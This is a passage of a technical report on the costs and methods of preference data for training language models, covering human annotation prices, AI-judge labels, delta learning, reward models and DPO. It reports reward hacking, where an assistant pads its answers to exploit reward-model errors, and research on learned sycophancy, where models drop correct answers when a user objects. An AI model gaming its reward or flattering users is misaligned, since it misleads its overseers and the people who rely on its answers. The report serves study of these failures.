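Annotation also involves overhead, which many estimates leave out. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises the cost of a simpler job, labelling 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech. The researchers paid £162 for the main work, £72 for a test and a pilot, and £77.92 in fees to the recruitment platform. Excluding the researchers' own time, the total was 8.3 cents a label, of which the main work accounted for 4.3 cents.

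| Source | Price of a comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | Fewer than 20 trained annotators |
| *Peering Through Preferences* | $0.17 per judgement | Crowdworkers at $18 an hour |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | List price for 304 words, without annotator training |
| *HRLAIF* | $0.88 | Three annotators per pair |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | General estimate |
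| Interconnects, 2023 | $5.64 | Estimated $8 million for Llama 2's data |
| Interconnects, 2025 | $5–20 | General estimate |

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates crowdworkers' labour alone at $1.30–1.55 per sample. Every figure above $2 per comparison comes from Lambert, who has worked on post-training for years but gives estimates rather than invoiced prices. The lower figures mostly come from research projects that counted little besides labour. A team planning to hire its own crowdworkers for short, general questions could reasonably start from them. The higher figures are a better guide for long conversations, expert subjects or a managed service, though there is less evidence for them.

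### Disagreement and the effective price

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons, where choosing at random would have produced 50% agreement. They suspected that this sample was harder than usual. Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors and 77% among a separate group who had labelled none of its training data. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's measures agreement between researchers and workers. OpenAI had also screened its contractors for agreement, while Anthropic had mostly judged its workers by how well they wrote.

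A simple model gives some idea of what these percentages mean. Assume that each pair has one right answer, and that each annotator finds it independently with probability q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a = q² + (1 − q)²

In this model, if two annotators agree 63% of the time, each is right with a probability q of about 76%. If they agree 73% of the time, q is about 84%. A buyer can improve on the weaker annotators by taking a majority vote of three, which is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). This raises accuracy from 76% to about 85% but triples the price. One screened annotator, at 84%, is almost as accurate as three unscreened ones, so careful hiring can save money even at twice the fee.

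Annotators share biases, such as a liking for long or neatly formatted answers, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most of them make. Some disagreements are also differences of taste, with no right answer. A vote also isn't always the best use of money. Anthropic instead collected one judgement on each of many varied conversations, hoping that the errors would average out in training.

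Nvidia took the opposite approach for HelpSteer2-Preference and paid for three to five judgements on nearly every pair. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and could not give a zero. The team kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if those spanned more than two points. A pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its closest three scores span four points. The team then averaged the three scores, rounded the result and dropped every pair that came to zero. A pair scored −1, −1 and 1 would therefore be dropped, even though two of the three annotators preferred the first answer.

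The first filter removed 10% of the pairs and the second removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118, or about 70% of the original pairs. Counting the judgements on discarded pairs, each remaining pair took between 4.3 and 7.1 judgements. At $1 a judgement, a usable comparison would cost $4.30 to $7.10. This kind of filtering alone could explain some of the gap between the low and high prices in the table.

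Filtering also makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.489 on the raw scores to 0.878 on the final set. Much of that rise comes from keeping the scores that agree, so the 0.878 measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and isn't comparable with Anthropic's 63%.

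Dropping unreliable workers also raises the price of usable data. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only the reliable workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, which is more than the first figure but less than the second.

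Clearer questions can reduce disagreement among annotators. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, but each pair then needed two judgements. Meta also separated helpfulness from safety, so that annotators could follow specific guidelines for each.

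### Open human datasets

Anthropic's 2022 dataset, usually called HH for "helpful and harmless", has been one of the most widely used. It contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, with around four comparisons in a typical conversation. Most of the comparisons came from American workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data.

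For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful reply at each turn, so that they could follow an attack through to the end. Bai and colleagues later regretted this because the conversations became steadily worse and contained few examples of a model handling a difficult request well. They believed that this made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. More annotators or higher pay would not have fixed the problem, because it came from the instructions. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

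HelpSteer2-Preference is less than a twentieth of the size of HH, but its labels are much cleaner. Wang and colleagues report that large reward models trained on HH scored no more than 60% on a hard test of telling good chat answers from better ones, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of model trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings, which cover the same answers as the preferences, scored over 80%. Cleaner labels probably explain part of the gap, but HH's answers also came from older and weaker models, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Testing whether labels are useful adds a cost that the price per label doesn't include. Nvidia at first held back the preference labels because the team lacked the resources to run experiments showing that they were useful.

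HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples:

| Part | Samples | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Standard screening |
| Code | 8,857 | Experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree |

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Each sample received three to five judgements, so the published set contains only about 19 to 32 judgements per person. The fixed cost of recruiting and testing each person is therefore spread over very few judgements, though Nvidia doesn't give a price.

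The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the three English-language parts, who tended to rate one answer as clearly better. A firm called Translated supplied the annotators for the multilingual part, whose ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained their annotators differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the answers closer in quality. Meta had noticed that instruction data from different vendors led to markedly different models, so a buyer who changes vendors may have to calibrate again.

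## Preference labels from AI models

A language model can do the annotator's job of picking the better of two answers. Published prices range from under a cent to about six cents per label, compared with 10 cents to $20 for a human comparison. In several experiments, assistants trained on these labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. However, the prices exclude the cost of creating the model that acts as judge. The judge also tends to repeat its mistakes, so buying more of its labels doesn't remove them.

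### How a judge model labels a pair

The developer starts with a prompt and collects two answers, from one model sampled twice or from two different models. The judge model receives instructions, the prompt and both answers, numbered 1 and 2. In the Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. Unlike a bare choice, a result of 0.7 to 0.3 also shows how clear the preference was.

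Judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. The Google team ran each pair twice, swapping the answers, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model did so for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. The usual remedy is to average the results from both orders. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a weak preference for A. If the second figure were 0.2, the average would be 0.5, and the preference for A when it came first would be due entirely to its position.

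Some teams also sample many judgements and take a majority vote. This makes labels more stable but not necessarily more accurate. When the Google researchers averaged 16 sampled lines of reasoning per pair, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. A vote can magnify a consistent error. If a judge picks the worse answer 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, a majority of 32 independent votes will be wrong about 84% of the time.

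### Origins

Anthropic introduced AI feedback for training assistants in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Crowdworkers still compared answers for helpfulness, but a model supplied the harmlessness labels by answering a multiple-choice question based on a written principle. Anthropic then trained one preference model on both kinds of label and used it for RL as before.

Anthropic called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and researchers in the Google study later compared AI and human labels on the same pairs of answers. Human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful conversation, compared with 73% and 64% for the model trained on human labels. Neither difference between the two kinds of labels was statistically significant. Raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels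 and 76% from the one trained on human labels. This is fairly strong evidence because only the labels differed and people judged the outcome, though the researchers trained only a small model on a few tasks.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used the method to build a large public dataset. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Four answers make up to six pairs, so the dataset yields about 340,000 comparisons. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's writing style wouldn't reveal which answer was better. The Allen Institute later used a similar method for Tülu 3.

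### Delta learning

A developer can label preferences without a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) treated the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. They argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality (the "delta") even when it can already write a better answer than either of them.

Their simplest experiment used a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, since the model imitated those answers. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to add headings rather than to write exactly three.

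The method also worked at a realistic scale. The Tülu 3 team had spent about $10,000, or 3.7 cents a prompt, to have GPT-4o score answers to 271,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but paired answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The resulting 8-billion-parameter assistant averaged 63.4 on 11 tests, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original data and 57.2 before preference training. The size rule matched GPT-4o's preference in 80.5% of the pairs they checked.

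The Allen Institute adopted the idea for Olmo 3. More SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B made its reasoning model worse, but DPO improved it when the team paired those answers with much weaker ones from Qwen 3 0.6B. For the instruction-following assistant, the team combined such pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. According to *Olmo 3*, switching to a newer judge and better answering models had at first made the judged pairs less useful, probably because the chosen and rejected answers were too alike. The team fixed this by always including a weak answering model and rejecting the worst answer. Both methods also favoured long answers, so in the chat data the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less.

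Later work has found problems with relying on a single pair of models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature of style that appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's answers and p₂ of the smaller one's. A program that looks only at this feature can guess which answer is "chosen" with accuracy

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose the preference labels always favor the larger of two models, which uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, while the smaller uses them in 30%. A program that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, will match the labels 75% of the time. Training on these labels can then reward bullet points instead of quality, and more data from the same two models won't correct this.

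In their experiments, judged data from many models raised the average scores of all six assistants they tested. Unjudged data from one pair of Qwen 3 models lowered the average for three of them, and the other three gained nothing or much less than from the judged data. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most assistants. It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues did so much better. Model size alone can't explain it, because three of the six assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters, as in the earlier work. A team that wants to save on judging should at least draw its answers from several pairs of models.

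Cheaper preference data can also introduce a fault that inspecting the data won't reveal. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, objected to their correct answers and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when their labels were reversed. The judged pairs alone had less than half the effect of the full set.

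Qwen 3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, and the student model learned this difference along with the difference in quality. Blank and colleagues found no example of the behaviour in the data, and removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs did little to reduce it. A team using these cheaper labels would therefore need a specific test for the fault, which adds to their cost.

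### Human and synthetic data on the same budget

Most comparisons of human and AI labels use the same number of each, which ignores the main attraction of AI labels, their low price. In *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026), Shourik Banerjee and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared human and AI labels bought with equal budgets. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on helpful conversation and on summarising Reddit posts. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data.

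Their price for human labels comes from a 2022 red-teaming project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. The workers cost at least $60,000, which is about $1.30 per sample for the roughly 45,000 samples released, or $1.55 for the 39,000 reported. The researchers used $1.30.

The researchers built the synthetic data themselves, using the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B to play both the user, with a randomly assigned persona, and the assistant, and to write two versions of the final answer. Qwen 3 32B then judged each pair 32 times in random order. At commercial rates per token, writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, or 1.02 cents in total for each of the 105,128 pairs that survived filtering. Summaries cost 1.94 cents a pair.

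Nearly all of that money went on repeated judging. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, would have cost a sixteenth as much and brought the price below a tenth of a cent, but the team would have had to discard or re-judge pairs where the two judgements differed.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
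| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

For each budget, the researchers ran SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The score is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came with the first few hundred dollars of spending, and further spending added little. With the most data, Olmo 3's helpfulness score fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that the improvement levelled off because they used only one small generator and one judge, so each further example added less that was new.

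Human data improved the models much more slowly than synthetic data as spending rose. With up to $1,000 of data, models trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 performed close to the untrained base models. With $13,000 of data, the Llama and Qwen models beat the best synthetic-data result on helpfulness, but the Olmo model did not.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama won 59% of comparisons with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, winning 41% of comparisons, but its win rate fell to 20% with $300 of human data. It returned to 42% at $7,800 and reached 53% at $15,600.

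The team also tried dividing $13,000 between the two sources. Spending 99% of the money on human data buys 9,900 human pairs, and the remaining 1% buys about 12,700 synthetic ones. When the human share is 95%, synthetic pairs outnumber human ones by almost seven to one. On average, mixed data did no better than the stronger of the two sources alone, and sometimes it did worse than both. Google's researchers had also found no gain from combining human and AI labels for summaries. Both teams simply combined the two kinds of data, so these results don't rule out a benefit from using human labels more selectively.

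### How far the result holds

The price of human labels is the least certain number in the study. It is based on wages paid four years earlier for a different task, and the researchers tested their conclusions only at prices between $1.00 and $1.60 a pair. HelpSteer3 includes repeated judgements and written reasons, so $5 a pair is quite plausible, which would bring the cost of the 10,000 pairs to $50,000. At 10 cents, the lowest price in the literature, they would cost $1,000, and human data would produce more helpful models than synthetic data in two of the three cases, at the same budget as the largest synthetic set. Work like HelpSteer3's is unlikely to be available for 10 cents, so the study's estimate is probably too low rather than too high. The ratio of about 130 to 1 between the human and synthetic prices is only a rough guide.

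Other estimates of the price of AI labels vary less:

| Source | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.06 per pair | Two GPT-4 judgements at 2023 prices |
| Geng and colleagues, on Tülu 3 | $0.037 per prompt | GPT-4o's scores for several answers |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | $0.010–0.019 per pair | Prompts, answers and 32 judgements |
| Interconnects, 2025 | Under $0.01 per sample | General estimate |

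The researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data might start to outperform synthetic data well below $13,000. They also counted only the cost of the data, although the largest synthetic set contains 127 times as many pairs as $1,000 of human data and takes correspondingly more computing to train on.

A model also judged which outputs were better. To check its judgments, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. This is a weak check, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On summarisation, the two researchers agreed on only 60% of comparisons, and guessing would give about 50%. The model's instructions for that task also put format and brevity ahead of content. Models trained on human data wrote 213 tokens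 on average and those trained on synthetic data wrote 92, so part of the gap in their results may reflect length. The claim that human data never catches up on summaries is therefore weaker than the finding on helpfulness.

Each result is an average of two runs with different random seeds. The two runs gave curves of the same shape, and the gap at low budgets is far too wide to be due to chance. Two runs are weaker evidence for the small differences between mixed and unmixed data.

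The larger problem is that the experiment compares whole datasets, not just labels. The synthetic answers came from a Tülu 3 model that had already been through SFT, partly on answers written by GPT-4o. Training a base model on those answers is distillation, which could explain much of the early gain even if the preference labels added little. The researchers also gave the generator a sample conversation from Anthropic's human dataset to guide its format, and filtered the results to match that dataset's lengths. The helpfulness test used prompts from the same dataset. As with other distilled data, the price leaves out what others spent on the generator, the judge and the human data used as a template.

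Starting with synthetic data is still sound advice for a small team that can download all of these. The study is weaker evidence that an AI-labelled pair is as good as a human-labelled one. The Google study is better evidence on that question.

### What human labels still add

For matters of taste, developers want to measure human preferences, and a judge's labels only predict them, so someone has to check the predictions. If a judge agrees with people about 75% of the time, a sample of 1,000 human comparisons measures the agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points. At $5 each, the comparisons would cost $5,000, or 1% of the price of the smallish vendor contract that Lambert describes. This is probably the best use of a small human budget, because the team learns whether the other 100,000 labels are worth having.

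Human labels matter most when no available judge is reliable. On summaries, the Google researchers' largest judge agreed with people 78.0% of the time and their smallest 62.7%, so a weak model can't simply replace human labelers. Delta learning doesn't avoid this problem, since the developer must know that the larger model is better at the task. For high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, the Google team recommends treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard. Interconnects reported in early 2025 that all the frontier laboratories still used human data for parts of both training and evaluation.

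Preference data from humans also needs checking. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three became worse than before training. Those scores reflect jokes and early visibility as well as useful answers. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score didn't solve the problem.

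Google's researchers suggested combining the two sources by training on AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the resulting model's answers, though neither study tested this. Annotators would then be labelling on-policy data and could concentrate on the faults the AI judge had missed.

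## Reward models

A reward model trained on human comparisons can score the thousands of new answers that the assistant writes during RL, which no one has labelled. Training it takes little compute once the comparisons exist. The larger costs come from collecting the comparisons, from replacing the reward model as the assistant changes, and from RL runs that go wrong because the scores were wrong.

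### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been through SFT, adding a layer that outputs a single number after the model has read the whole answer. The reward model can be much smaller than the assistant. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

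P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is therefore

L = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Training corrects such mistakes more strongly. If training widens the original gap from 0.8 to 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

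Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. A score of 3 therefore means only that the answer should beat a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt, not that it is good.

The basic loss also ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one answer to the other. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two answers' scores, so that a clear preference required a wider gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements from it diminished at scale, according to *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on post-training. A team buying labels should check that it will use ratings of preference strength before paying extra for them.

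### What a reward model costs

For a team that pays people to compare answers, the comparisons cost far more than training the reward model. At $5 each, 100,000 comparisons cost $500,000 and contain 200,000 answers. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 939,344 SFT examples cost $384, so training a reward model of that size on 200,000 texts of similar length should cost roughly $80. Developers typically train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

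The reward model adds to the cost of RL because it has to process every answer the assistant writes. Its computation rises roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter reward model needs about nine times as much as an 8-billion-parameter one.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested whether a larger reward model produces a better assistant. They trained a 13-billion-parameter assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the assistant's average score over 11 tests only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from school arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The larger reward model had performed much better when the researchers tested it directly, so they concluded that improvements in a reward model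 are hard to pass on to the assistant.

Because old comparisons lose value as the assistant changes, a developer should budget for a series of reward models, each with its own tests.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes in unusual detail how a team can extend a modest number of human judgements to millions of comparisons. The company Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of them, and many of the labels were unreliable.

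Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled the pairs over about nine months. For each pair, they had notes on what a good answer should contain. They used a search engine to check facts and could ask language models to run code, but they had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the model got wrong and labelled those next. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

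The remaining work needed no annotators. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the rest of the public data. They kept a pair if its label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. The final set had 26 million pairs. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and with 92% of the reversals the filters had made.

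The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 in nine months. At an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, the labels cost between $8,000 and $82,000. That is cheap for a dataset of this size, but some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, the team didn't have to pay for the original answers, and the figure leaves out engineers' time.

Adding data without checking it barely improved the reward model. In an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than training on the small starting set. With curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six tests. That 8-billion-parameter model was preliminary, but the final one leads by 85.8 to 73.8 on the average of seven tests. Skywork needed its human-checked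 data and trained filters to find the 290,000 pairs, so a team can't get them for the price per label alone.

Most of the improvement came from human work. In a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, a version without human guidance reached 74.5 and the full method reached 83.0. Annotators' working conditions also affected the results. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who had the notes, search and language models. Labels made without these aids could therefore be poor value even if they cost less.

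The researchers also sketch a $50,000 budget, assuming 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a machine label guided by human examples and 1 cent for each automatically filtered pair. They propose spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided labels and several million filtered pairs. But the guided labels alone would use up the second $25,000. Filtering three million pairs, for example, would add $30,000 at their own prices, bringing the total to about $80,000.

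### Over-optimisation

Reward models make mistakes, and RL tends to exploit them. For example, if annotators usually preferred longer answers because those answers were also more complete, the reward model may give high scores for length alone. The assistant can then raise its score by padding its answers, and it adds more padding as training continues. This is called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

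Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" measure of true quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. When they optimised an assistant's answers against the smaller models, the gold model's score for those answers rose at first and then fell.

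They also fitted formulas to the curves. The simplest applies to best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality is

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the assistant's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β reflects how fast its errors eat into the gain.

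With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, the gain falls to 0.75, so the extra computation makes the result worse. The RL formula replaces the second d with a logarithm, but its curve also rises and then falls.

More comparisons raised the peak. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't help at all. Developers often add a penalty to RL that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, but in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping RL earlier.

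Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory it grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. With few comparisons, log M sets the limit, and any optimisation beyond that point risks exploiting errors. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M fitted the results far better than M or its square root, though for the smallest reward models log M fitted about equally well.

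If the gain followed the formula exactly, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase it by only 12%. At $5 each, the extra comparisons would cost $450,000. The percentage is a rough guide, since the fitted curves also include a constant. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and approximated RL by reweighting sampled answers instead of running it, and they used no human labels. Even so, they suggest that a team with a reasonable number of sound comparisons will gain little by buying many more of the same kind.

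Over-optimisation can turn a saving on the reward model into a larger expense. Suppose a team saves $20,000 by buying fewer comparisons and then spends $30,000 on an RL run. If the answers improve and later deteriorate, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose only part of the run. If the scores were misleading from the start, it has to buy the comparisons and repeat the run, which leaves it $30,000 worse off than if it had bought them before the first run.

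The team also needs other tests to notice the problem, because the reward model's scores keep going up. One test may not be enough. When Ivison and colleagues trained their assistant past the usual point, it kept improving on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a model, while its results on arithmetic and precise instructions fell.

### Testing a reward model

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before they pay for RL. The usual test is to have it score answers of known quality and count how often the best one gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a test of this kind with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

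The six categories are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one correct colour. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, and the best of them, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, reached 84.1.

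The researchers then had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87, so RewardBench 2 is a good guide for that use.

The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to RL. Malik and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B by PPO with 17 different reward models. Those with very low scores produced poor assistants, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different starting model than the assistant, such as Meta's Llama Instruct, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise copying the recipe of a top reward model and rebuilding it from one's own assistant instead of downloading the finished model,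 so a free download may save less money than it appears to.

Skywork's own RL experiments complicate this advice. The table gives average scores on four chat tests:

| Reward model used for RL | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
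| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter V2 model is built on Llama but also gave the best result for Qwen, so a shared origin is not always essential. These results come from chat tests, whereas Malik and colleagues averaged nine tests that included mathematics and coding. A mismatch may therefore do more harm to mathematics and coding than to chat.

The table also shows that an old benchmark can mislead. The earlier 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on the original RewardBench, but Llama performed worse after RL with it than after SFT alone. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on that benchmark went with worse results after RL. A short trial run with the actual assistant is safer than relying on a ranking.

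### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO, which needs no separate reward model, from the usual goal of RL. That goal is to maximise the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x, minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the starting model. This problem has a known solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

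Here π_ref is the starting model, π is the ideal assistant, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be rearranged to give the score:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the remainder into the reward model's loss gives the DPO objective:

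L = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β ln [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The assistant's own probabilities now take the place of the scores.

At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 3. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two terms is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

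DPO avoids the computation needed for a separate reward model and, more importantly, the engineering work of RL. It skips the slow step of generating new answers during training, and it doesn't need the extra "value" model that PPO trains to estimate future rewards. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method of preference training and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency.

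A developer who uses DPO instead of a reward model still has to pay for comparisons, and gives up a tool that can score new answers, filter data or choose among several replies. RL with a reward model can also learn from prompts that have no labelled answers. When Ivison and colleagues used arithmetic prompts in this way with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 46% to 62%. Standard DPO can learn only from the answers already in its dataset. Online versions collect comparisons of the assistant's latest answers, but someone or something has to label them, which brings back part of the cost.

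DPO does not avoid over-optimisation either. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that have no separate reward model.

### DPO against RL

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These tasks were fairly narrow, and PPO did slightly better in later comparisons on broader ones.

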